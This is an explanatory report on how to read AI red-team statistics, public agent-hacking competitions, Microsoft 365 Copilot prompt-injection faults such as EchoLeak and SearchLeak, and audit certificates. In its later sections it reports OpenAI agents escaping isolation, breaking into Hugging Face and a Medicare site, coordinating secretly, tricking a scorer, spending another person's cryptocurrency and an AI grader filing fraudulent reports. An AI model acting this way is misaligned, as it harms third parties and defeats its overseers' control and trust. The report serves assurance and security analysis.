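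Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to a smaller Llama 2 model without a jailbreak, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers vary a lot. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model with about 50 tries. The two experiments used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but much of the jailbreak's apparent power may have come from repetition.

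Those 160 requests also had a validity problem, because many of them were harmless. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten about political activities, one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Yet the earlier study cited a success rate above 80% in this category as evidence that OpenAI's models broke the company's own rules. A tester of the claims assistant would make the same mistake by recording a leak whenever the assistant told a policyholder their own policy number.

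### Who decides that an attack worked

If a language model judges the responses, its mistakes change the rate in a predictable way:

Reported rate = (share of real successes it recognises × true rate) + (share of failures it wrongly flags × (1 − true rate))

A judge's scoring errors can make one of two equally vulnerable systems look worse. Suppose that half of the attacks on each system succeed. On the first system, the judge correctly flags 76% of the successes and wrongly flags 16% of the failures, so the reported success rate is 46%. On the second, it flags 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures, so the reported rate is 60%. The second system looks 14 points worse, even though the judge is right 80% of the time on both. This example is from Chouldechova and colleagues, and *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers*, published by the red-teaming software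 maker Promptfoo, sets out the arithmetic.

False alarms matter more when real successes are rare. If 1% of attacks succeed, a judge that recognises 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures will produce a measured success rate of 5.9%, and about 85% of the reported successes will be false alarms.

Changing the judge can reverse which model appears more vulnerable. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge put a jailbreak's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

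The makers of the claims assistant can avoid the problem for some harms. For example, a simple program can check the mail server's log to see whether a file went to an outside address. Logs don't record whether a reply was misleading or unfairly vague, so for those harms the insurer should ask how often the judge agreed with people who read the same replies.

How organisers count infrastructure failures can also change a red-team result. The competition in *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) set attacking AI systems against defending ones, and its records include 838 attacker wins that resulted from infrastructure problems. The spread in success rates between defenders is 26.5 percentage points if those contests are excluded and 44.7 if they are counted as wins.

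### What finding nothing shows

If 300 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate may still be above zero. Statisticians usually express this uncertainty as a 95% upper bound, the highest success rate at which all 300 attacks would still fail 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^300 = 0.05 gives a bound of about 1%. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the bound at roughly 3 ÷ n after n attacks with no successes.

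Rates well below the bound remain plausible. A system with a true rate of 0.5% would pass all 300 trials about 22% of the time (0.995^300). A criminal who then sent it 300 emails with the same chance of success would have a 78% chance of stealing something. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the testers would need about 30,000 trials without a successful attack, which is realistic only with automated tests such as those RAMPART repeats.

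*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports 140 valid multi-step attacks on browser-operating agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, none of which succeeded. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 2% for the two models together, or about 4% for each if each faced half of the attacks. The raw count was 2 successes in 158, but the study excluded the task that produced both because its correct bank balance had changed during the experiment.

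The study also repeated the main techniques from four earlier papers against the newer models, and all 40 attempts failed. Earlier research on such systems had reported success rates of 13% to 98%, but the headline figures came mostly from older models or the weakest model tested. The result is good news about the newer models, but after 40 failures the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%, and that limit applies only to attacks like the ones the researchers tried.

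### Attackers who learn from failure

These calculations assume that every try has the same chance of success and that no try affects the next. Red-team tests often break both assumptions.

Many attacks in a large test may be near-copies of one another. Zorz (2026) reports on research in which training on more injection attacks left AI agents easier to hijack, and warns that a larger set of attacks may contain the same one many times. This repetition makes a test that finds no failures look like stronger evidence than it is. If the claims assistant obeys hidden instructions only when they arrive in a spreadsheet, a team won't find the flaw by sending 300 ordinary emails, or even 3,000 more.

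An average can hide similar differences. A 1% success rate might mean that each attempt has a 1% chance of leaking any given customer's file, or that one file in a hundred leaks every time and the rest never do. After 392 attempts on each file, the attacker would have about 98% of the files in the first case and 1% in the second.

Real attackers also adapt, changing their approach after a refusal. The automated attacker in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) revised its attacks after each round. Against simulated customer-records software, it succeeded about 37% of the time in the first round, over 85% within three rounds and nearly always within ten. Three independent attempts, each with a 37% chance of success, would have produced at least one success only about 75% of the time.

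The best evidence on adaptation comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Attacks adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A fixed set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time against one model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, while adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time.

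The 96% does not predict how often attacks on the claims inbox would succeed, because Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in some tests, the confidence score of the filter they were trying to evade. A fraudster who emails an insurer gets much less feedback. Still, a buyer could learn almost nothing from the original 2% about how well the model would resist a determined attacker.

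The study left out defences in which the system plans its actions before it reads any outside material, because most of the chosen attacks would have been certain to fail. Such defences suit only some tasks. The mail server's block on outside addresses has a similar advantage. With a control like this, the insurer can learn more by checking whether anyone can bypass it than by counting how many emails the model resisted.

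### People against automated attackers

On Dreadnode's website, users who automated at least some of their attempts solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. Mulla and colleagues conclude that automation has a clear advantage, although people were sometimes faster at challenges that needed creativity.

In this observational study, users chose their own methods, and the more skilled ones may have been more likely to write a program. The researchers also had to infer who had used automation, partly by counting any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated, so some of the apparent benefit of automation may come from persistence. Dreadnode's own staff did the analysis.

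Nasr and colleagues compared people with an automated search program on 29 scenarios that both had attacked. The program succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 queries for each. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded. However, the program ran only once on each scenario, while up to several hundred people might try the same one. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

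A company would have received a very different report depending on which of those three it hired, although the systems were the same. Success rates also varied between attackers in *Adaptive Adversaries*, by 23.3 points. On Dreadnode's website, 41% of users solved no challenges. A low attack success rate may therefore reflect the testers' skill as much as the product's security, and a buyer should ask what else the same testers have broken.

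Human and AI testers may not receive the same task. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) compares the instructions that earlier exercises gave to each. Those for people tended to be long and specific to a field, and often called for particular expertise, while those for AI testers mostly aimed at harm in general. If a person with experience of insurance fraud finds more problems than an AI tester told to "cause harm", the instructions may explain part of the difference.

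Automated testers have probably improved since these comparisons. In July 2026 OpenAI described a model it had trained to attack its other models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had already saturated the usual robustness tests, meaning their scores were too high to show differences between them. A near-perfect score on such a test therefore gives the insurer little reason to prefer a vendor's product.

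### Public competitions against AI agents

The largest tests of AI agents have been public competitions run by the security company Gray Swan and sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several large AI laboratories. Participants won money for making anonymised models break rules in simulated workplaces. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition held in March and April 2025, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later one.

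| | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | about 1,800,000 | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | about 3.4% | about 3.2% |

The two rates in the last row measure different things, so their similarity doesn't show that agents hardly improved between the competitions. In the first, participants could talk to the agent directly or plant instructions in material it read. In the second, they could only plant instructions, and in nearly every scenario an attack counted only if the agent's final reply also gave the user no sign of it. The first paper's headline rate is 12.7%, which differs from the rate in the table because it divides by user sessions instead of attempts.

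In the first competition, participants eventually made every model misbehave in every way the organisers had listed. The organisers then replayed a selection of the successful attacks. With one query, models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, and with ten queries most models did so in nearly all of them. Because these attacks had already worked on at least one model, a fraudster starting from nothing would need more tries.

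The later competition comes closer to a fair comparison between models. The judging process was the same for all of them, the organisers hid the models' names, and most models attracted a similar number of attackers. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models faced the same 37 scored scenarios, but three others could not process images and skipped the scenarios that involved operating a screen. The gap between these rates is too large to be chance, and the models' ranking stayed largely stable throughout the competition.

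The right figure depends on what the buyer fears. Attackers got Gemini 2.5 Pro to carry out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but roughly half of those did not count because its reply did not meet the other criteria for success, such as concealing the attack. An insurer would want to count them, since a stolen file is a loss even if the assistant mentions the theft. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, but participants still succeeded against it in 13 of 37 scenarios, and the attacks that beat it worked on every other model between 44% and 81% of the time.

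Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the rates as measures of security in real use. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which made the task easier than a real attack. But they had only one turn, so they could not build up to a request over several emails.

A product can have a different attack success rate from the model it is built on. *OpenART* (2026) combined five models with 15 agents, the software that connects a model to its tools. The choice of model accounted for 73.6% of the variation in attack success and the choice of agent for 25.2%. The insurer's choice of model for its claims assistant therefore matters, but the assistant itself still needs to be tested.

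Results like these also go out of date quickly. The second competition now recurs, with rounds up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported that Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform in October with $300,000 in prizes for attacks on leading companies' models. The company also publishes scores for new models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the unit for its tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse as the "chance of a break within one attempt". Every vendor could state its units like this at no cost.

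Another option is to measure how long skilled testers need to break a system's safeguards. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement, states that the time the institute's testers took to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, a roughly 40-fold increase. They could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. Time depends on the testers' skill, but unlike a percentage, it shows a buyer how much effort an attack would take a criminal.

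### Claims that a report can support

A red-team report is most convincing when it claims that a weakness exists. One reproducible success is enough to prove this, regardless of how the testers chose their attacks or how many failed. Chouldechova and colleagues call this kind of red-teaming an "existence proof" and exclude it from their criticism. The 3 leaks in 200 attempts prove that the claims assistant can leak a file, even if nobody knows how often it would do so in real use.

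A report can also support the claim that a repair stopped particular attacks, if the same team repeated them under the same conditions and enough of them had worked before the repair. It can put an upper bound on the success rate of a stated kind of attack. It cannot show that a product is secure, because untried attacks might succeed and a model that detects a test might behave differently with real customers. Customers therefore need to monitor the product in use, but this may be getting harder. In its tests of models before release, the UK AI Security Institute found that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

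Two vendors' separate reports seldom support a claim that one product is safer than the other. Suppose one vendor reports that 2% of its testers' emails worked, and a rival reports that its testers achieved 6% of their goals with ten emails for each goal. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, ten emails per goal would achieve about 18% of the goals against the first product, compared with 6% against the second. On these figures the second product is safer, even though its reported rate is three times as high, unless its testers were less skilled or its judge missed more of the successes.

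The insurer could get a better answer by hiring one team to attack both products, each connected to the same invented customer records, with the same goals, time and rules for judging success. The team should also record how much ordinary work each product completes, because a claims assistant that answered no emails would have an attack success rate of zero. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, one filter cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

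## What went wrong after release

A red team can report only on the attacks it tried. Once a product is on sale, customers, researchers and criminals try others, and the faults they find are evidence of how well the earlier tests worked. Microsoft 365 Copilot is a good product to follow over time because it resembles a much larger version of the claims assistant, searching a company's emails, files and meetings to answer employees' questions. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024. Microsoft's AI Red Team has tested the company's copilots, and this one also has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Even so, at least four serious faults in it became public between June 2025 and June 2026.

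### Four faults in Microsoft 365 Copilot

| Fault | Made public | Weakness | Found by | Time to fix | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | June 2025 | Prompt injection by email, combined with gaps in web controls | Aim Security | About four months | None |
| Audit-log gap | August 2025 | No record of some files that Copilot opened | Zenity, then Pistachio | 44 days from Pistachio's report | Incomplete logs for an unknown number of customers |
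| Label failure | February 2026 | Coding error | Unclear | About four weeks from the start of the fault | Copilot summarised confidential emails |
| SearchLeak | June 2026 | Prompt injection by link, combined with two web flaws | Varonis | Not published | None reported |

EchoLeak was a prompt-injection flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that let an outsider steal a company's data by sending an employee one email. The employee did not have to click on anything. The email contained hidden instructions, which Copilot would read later when it searched the mailbox to answer a question. Microsoft had built in several defences against such attacks, including a filter for injected instructions and limits on links in Copilot's replies. Researchers at Aim Security, a start-up, got past all of them after studying Copilot for about three months.

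Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft tried a first fix in April, found related problems and completed the repair in May. In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss put the delay at five months and called it "on the (very) high side". Gruss said one reason was that the flaw was so new that it took time to involve the right Microsoft teams and explain it to them. Even a critical finding can be delayed for a long time when it is unclear which team should handle it.

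Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio found the audit-log gap by accident. He was testing whether the company's software could read Copilot's log entries and noticed that some were missing. A user could make Copilot omit the entry for a file just by asking, so an employee about to join a competitor could have read files without creating the usual log entries.

Korman reported the problem on 4 July 2025, and Microsoft scheduled the full fix for 17 August. It rated the flaw Important on its severity scale but did not list it in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. On 14 August it told Korman that it did not plan to inform customers, according to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*. Korman's article appeared on 19 August, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025). Korman later learned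 that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the same gap a year earlier.

Microsoft found no sign of misuse in its second set of logs, which suggests that no data was stolen, but this does not help a hospital that gave a court or regulator its standard log as a complete record of who had opened a patient's file.

Companies can label an email as confidential and set rules that keep it away from Microsoft's Copilot. For four weeks from 21 January 2026, a coding error let Copilot read and summarise such emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, VentureBeat reported. The UK's National Health Service was among the organisations affected. Microsoft has not disclosed how many others were affected or what data Copilot processed. The harm may have been small, because people usually wrote the emails in their own Sent Items. But an organisation that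 had promised patients or clients to keep certain emails out of AI tools unknowingly broke that promise.

SearchLeak was a flaw in the business version of Microsoft's Copilot that let an attacker obtain emails, meeting details and files if an employee clicked one link to a genuine Microsoft address (Taler, 2026). Taler works for Varonis, the security company that found the flaw. Varonis had already used the AI part of the attack against the consumer version of Copilot and was surprised that it also worked on the business version, which was supposed to have stronger protection. Microsoft fixed the flaw and rated it critical, although its published scale for AI normally gives an injection that requires a click the lower rating of Important. Taler does not say when Varonis reported the flaw.

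### Which team could have caught each fault

EchoLeak and SearchLeak would have been hard for a narrowly focused security team to find, even though data theft is its responsibility, because both combined an AI weakness with ordinary software flaws. Taler points out that each of SearchLeak's three parts might have seemed manageable alone, and that the attack would have failed if any one had been missing. Testing only the language model would have shown that it sometimes follows a stranger's instructions, which was already well known, while testing only the website would have found two familiar flaws of a kind that is more than ten years old. Somebody had to test the whole product to see that a stranger could read the company's mail.

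Engineers can't guarantee that a language model will never follow hidden instructions, but they can repair a website, and one such repair may be enough to stop the attack. However, EchoLeak and SearchLeak both sent stolen data out through a Microsoft web service that Copilot's interface trusted. After EchoLeak, the security team could have listed every trusted service capable of passing data to an outsider. That might have exposed the path SearchLeak used a year later, though this is easier to see in hindsight.

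A compliance team could have found the missing log entries with much less work by asking Copilot about a few dozen files, wording each request differently, and counting the entries in the log. A privacy team could have tested the labels by putting an invented confidential email in each mail folder and asking Copilot what the email said. VentureBeat attributes the fault to nobody having tested the two folders. That is a guess, but the start date suggests that the labels had worked until a software change in January. If so, an automatic test that ran after every change, like the ones RAMPART runs for prompt injection, would probably have caught the fault the same day.

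So someone without an attacker's skills could have found two of the four faults by checking whether the logs and labels worked. A red team drawn entirely from security might never think of these tests. Customers can run them with an ordinary login, and VentureBeat recommends repeating the label test every month. Customers have good reason to test because their own security software raised no alert about the label failure, which happened entirely inside Microsoft's systems.

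### The break-in at Hugging Face

A vendor's customers also depend on it to tell them when something has gone wrong. OpenAI's incidents in 2026 are a good test of whether a vendor will do so, although they happened during training and internal testing, not in products it had sold.

In July, OpenAI tested how well its models could attack computer systems, with some safeguards switched off and the AI agents isolated. The agents escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and data. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

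| Date | What people knew or disclosed |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity. Staff trace it to the test and decide that they need not stop it. |
| 5 July | After a second alert, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal software service. They shut it down and block the route, and testing resumes on 7 July. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
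| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent system has attacked it. It does not know whose. |
| 20 July | Following a third alert the day before, OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |
| 5 August | OpenAI reveals at a security conference that the agents had coordinated on a secret message board. |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish detailed reports. |

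OpenAI took 23 days from the first alert to understand what had happened, and it issued a public statement a day later. During that time, on 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Hugging Face had by then reported the break-in to the police and other law enforcement agencies, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

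OpenAI accepts that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. It also calculates that its new system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they had already received two others. A more convincing change is the new rule that staff should pause an experiment if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

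In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) credited its own security team with discovering the activity but did not mention the two earlier alerts or the message board. Three days later, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised a technical report but had not set a date. A customer who receives a similar first notice about the claims assistant should treat it as provisional and ask when a full account will follow.

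### An outside investigation on the company's terms

OpenAI invited METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

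OpenAI said in July that the agents broke in to get the test answers. After investigating, METR concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. A company that based its repairs on the first explanation might have hidden the answers better without fixing the scorer.

The investigators had only limited independence. OpenAI chose them, set the dates and the seven questions they could study, and could remove any non-public information from their report. They took no fee, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI at first allowed them two days on its premises and later invited them back twice, for six days in all. METR says it was aware of the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

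Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, lists what they could not examine in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*: how well the safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and how good OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were. Customers would most want to know these things.

Readers who commented on LessWrong's posting of the report also questioned the investigators' heavy reliance on AI. The investigators used AI because they had far too many transcripts to read, and the model they used most had played a small part in the attack. METR had noticed that one of its AI analysts described a deceptive act too generously. One commenter wrote that the result "cannot be called an independent report in any sense".

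METR's report is good evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. METR published the terms and stated that, apart from the removals the report identifies, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. It also published findings that embarrassed OpenAI. The report provides almost no assurance about how OpenAI handled the incident, because that question was outside its scope. OpenAI's own report states that outside advisers it had engaged, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate the key findings, and that its safety governance bodies, including a board committee, reviewed the investigation and the repairs.

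### The Medicare portal and OpenAI's list of cases

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent read some internal program files and settings as well as public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of past test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed the agency that runs Medicare, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there noticed the email until the next afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived, and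 the public learned of it later that month. The prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to the headline of Kobie's report for IT Pro (2026).

The agency waited 83 days to hear from OpenAI. For as many as 54 of those days, OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach, and only better monitoring could have shortened that period. But for at least 29 days, its security team had the incident on record while the agency did not know that its website was open to attack. No recorded technical difficulty explains this second delay. The government then lost more than a week itself. An insurer could guard against the last two delays by specifying in its contract how soon after discovery the software company must report a breach and to which named person, with a telephone number that somebody answers at weekends.

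OpenAI began publishing such cases more systematically in September. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* describes the first six reports under a new disclosure framework, which covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) puts the total at 19 cases by 16 October. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

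In one June case, an agent got round the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The AI model grading the agent's work did not consistently mark this as wrong. In another, an agent found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet and used it to pay for something, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI learned of that payment in September. In the most recent case, from 6 October, an AI grader tried to submit fraudulent reports about its own evaluation. A provider that uses AI to judge its red-team results should therefore have people check a sample of the judgements.

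### Outside discovery as a sign of health

These events can also be read more favourably. Every complex product has faults, so in a working assurance system outsiders should look for them, the company should listen and repair them, and the findings should then be published. EchoLeak fits that description well. Aim did not publish the flaw until Microsoft had fixed it, Microsoft publicly thanked Aim, and there is no evidence that criminals used the flaw. Reddy and Gujral describe it as coordinated disclosure that prevented harm. SearchLeak also became public after the repair, but without dates nobody can judge how quickly Microsoft acted.

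An outsider had disclosed the gap in the audit logs a year earlier, but customers found out that their logs were incomplete only when Korman decided to tell them. Microsoft said it did not list the flaw because it had repaired its own servers and customers had nothing to install. That reasoning overlooks another purpose of disclosure, because customers who did not need to act to be safe in future still needed to know which of their old records they could trust.

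OpenAI deserves some credit for its list, because outsiders could hardly have discovered most of those cases. If customers hold each published case against the company, its competitors will publish less. But OpenAI started the list only after the Hugging Face attack had made it difficult to say nothing, and California has since sued the company over that attack. OpenAI will deserve more credit if it still publishes embarrassing cases when nobody is asking about them.

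### The missing denominator

The four Copilot faults prove that serious problems got past Microsoft's tests. They don't show how good the tests were, since that depends on how many problems the tests caught:

Share caught = faults caught before release ÷ (faults caught + faults found later + faults still hidden)

Microsoft has not published how many serious faults its teams caught in Copilot before release, so readers cannot calculate the teams' success rate from the four that escaped. If no faults remained hidden, catching 196 would mean a success rate of 98%, while catching only four would mean 50%. Hidden faults would lower either figure.

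Even the number of faults found after release is uncertain. Roughly 400 of the AI cases that Microsoft's security response centre opened in 2025 remained after staff dismissed the rest. These cases span all of the company's AI products, and some may be duplicates or minor, but four well-known faults in one product are clearly a small part of the total.

OpenAI's published incidents are hard to convert into a useful rate. The review that found the Medicare breach covered "billions" of runs. Assuming two billion, the 19 published cases would amount to about one in 100 million runs. But the Hugging Face attack alone involved some 700 agents, so counting agents instead of incidents would make the rate dozens of times higher. Most of the runs may also have given the agent no opportunity to break into anything, and reviewers can count only the incidents they noticed.

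A vendor could estimate how many faults remain undiscovered in the claims assistant by using a method that biologists use to count fish. It would hire two teams to search the assistant separately. If the first team found ten faults, the second found eight, and four were on both lists, the estimated total would be 10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20. The teams would have found 14 different faults, leaving about six undiscovered. The method assumes that every fault is equally easy to find. Both teams will tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The insurer would still learn more from this estimate than from a statement that all known issues have been fixed.

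It is unclear how many public faults Copilot would have had by now without red-teaming. Comparing it with an untested competitor would not settle this, because researchers look hardest at famous products, where a discovery brings them attention and customers. Aim spent three months on Copilot, while probably nobody outside the software company has spent even three days on the claims assistant. If the insurer has to choose between a vendor with four published and repaired faults and one with none, it should first ask the second vendor who has looked for faults in its product.

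## Audit reports and certificates: what they examine and how reliable they are

The insurer can't spend three months attacking every product it buys, as Aim did with Copilot, so it asks the software company for documents signed by an outsider. The company might send a SOC 2 report on its controls, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for how it manages AI, or a certificate for AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents. These documents come from very different examinations, though they can look much the same on a sales page.

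### What an accountant examines for a SOC 2 report

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on the controls a company uses to protect its customers' data. It is a kind of attestation, in which the company makes statements about its controls and the accountant tests whether they are true. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules, and only a licensed accounting firm may sign. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* lists five subjects that a report can cover: security, availability, processing integrity (whether the system does its work completely and accurately), confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security, but the company chooses whether to add the others, so the insurer's privacy team should check that the report covers privacy.

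There are two types of report. For Type I, the accountant judges whether the controls are well designed on a particular date. For Type II, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

Suppose the software company states that a manager approves every new login to the customer database. The accountant might pick 25 logins created during the period and look for the approvals. If one is missing, the report should mention it as an exception, although the overall opinion may still be favourable. A sample can also miss the problem. If managers had skipped the approval for 5% of logins, a sample of 25 would have a 28% chance of including none of those logins (0.95^25).

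The claims assistant also has a database login, which a manager approved. The accountant would find nothing wrong, but the assistant could still obey the hidden text in the windscreen email. That attack needs no unauthorised login, so the control can work exactly as the company described without preventing it.

The insurer should also check what the report excludes. A company may leave its suppliers' controls out of the examination, and for an AI product one of those suppliers could be the laboratory that runs the language model. Most reports also list controls that the customer must operate itself, such as removing the logins of staff who leave.

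In a SOC 2 examination, accountants give an opinion and list their tests, and readers have to judge whether those tests cover the risks they care about. "SOC 2 compliant" is a sales phrase; according to the Journal of Accountancy, accountants never use the word "compliance" in these examinations.

### AI-specific evidence in the SOC 2 criteria

The AICPA wrote its current criteria in 2017 for service companies in general, including payroll processors and cloud hosts. Critics object that the criteria name no AI-specific evidence, such as an attack success rate, a test for prompt injection or a record of which model version answered a customer. Two accountants examining nearly identical AI claims assistants could both follow the criteria even if one read the red-team findings and the other ignored them.

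Defenders of general criteria usually say that they last longer. A vendor has to identify the risks to its own service and can add controls for them, which the accountant must then test. For example, the software company could state that its mail server blocks any address that is not on the claim, and the accountant could check the server's settings and logs. This is an advantage, but only if the vendor volunteers the control. A vendor that has never thought about prompt injection will not have listed any controls against it for the accountant to test.

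The accountant also does not test the product by attacking it. The guidance published with the criteria mentions penetration tests as one way managers can check their controls, but does not require these tests.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and accreditation

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the policies, duties and routines an organisation uses to control its work with AI. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, choose controls, audit itself, and have senior managers review the results. The standard lists 38 controls. An organisation can leave some out if it records its reasons in a statement of applicability, which the insurer should ask to see.

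Certificates are issued by separate companies, not by the standards bodies. The companies' auditors read the organisation's documents, interview its staff and sample its records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year.

In most countries, a national body such as UKAS in Britain accredits certification companies. It examines whether they are competent and impartial, and sends assessors to watch some of their audits. ISO/IEC 42006 sets out what certifiers need to judge AI management systems. Accreditation is usually voluntary, so an unaccredited certifier can legally sell a certificate that looks just as official. The insurer can check a certifier's status on the accreditation body's public register in a few minutes. But even a good accreditation body sees only a sample of audits and does not repeat them.

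The accreditor examines the certifier, the certifier examines the organisation's routines, and the organisation examines its product. Neither the accreditor nor the certifier has to test the claims assistant itself, so they may not notice if the organisation has examined it badly.

An auditor certifying Microsoft 365 Copilot could truthfully have confirmed that Microsoft had assessed the product's risks, tested it and assigned people to fix its faults, even when an outsider could still use the EchoLeak vulnerability to steal a company's email. Copilot's certificate gives customers a reason to think that somebody is responsible for finding such flaws. They cannot learn from the certificate alone how often attacks succeed, which risks Microsoft has accepted, or how serious a finding must be to stop a release. Organisations set their own risk criteria under the standard, so one certified company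 might block a product that another would sell.

The certificate should be better evidence of how a company responds to reported problems, because the standard covers how outsiders report them. By that measure, the year it took to fix Copilot's audit-log gap after it was first disclosed is more troubling than EchoLeak.

### AIUC-1 and the partnership with the AICPA

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, wrote AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and connected it to insurance. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. In its early versions, outside testers had to attack the agent at least every three months, and auditors examined the policies and safeguards around it once a year. The insurer would therefore have some fairly recent information about the claims assistant itself.

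| | SOC 2 Type II | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it examines | A company's controls over customers' data | The system by which an organisation manages AI | An AI agent and the safeguards around it |
| Does anyone have to attack the product? | No | No | Yes |
| Who examines | A licensed accounting firm | A certification body, which may be accredited | Outside auditors and testers under AIUC's scheme |
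| Renewal | No fixed expiry, but customers usually expect a new report each year | Every three years, with yearly audits | Yearly, with tests every three months |

Insurance could make the testing stricter, because an insurer loses money when the products it covers fail more often than it expected. Suppose one in 50 insured products causes a £1 million loss each year. The insurer must then collect £20,000 a year from each vendor to cover claims alone. If lax tests let in products that fail twice as often, it must collect £40,000 from each or lose money. An accountant whose audit is too lenient doesn't bear these losses unless somebody sues.

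This incentive applies only to losses the policy covers. If the policy excludes leaks of medical records, or pays no more than £1 million however many people are harmed, the insurer has little reason to test for those leaks or for failures that would cause larger losses. AIUC also gains when more vendors want its certificate, which gives it an incentive to test less strictly. The buyer of a claims assistant should ask for the policy's exclusions, since these are the risks the insurer was unwilling to take.

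In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification. According to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026), the partners, who are selling the certification, say it provides the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. The partnership makes sense because accountants can lose their licences and have long-standing rules on independence, while AIUC has a standard that covers the product. The AICPA also has an interest in the scheme's success, because it represents the accountants who could earn fees from it. The certification is too new for anyone to know whether certified agents leak less data than others.

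### The accountants' warning about fast audits

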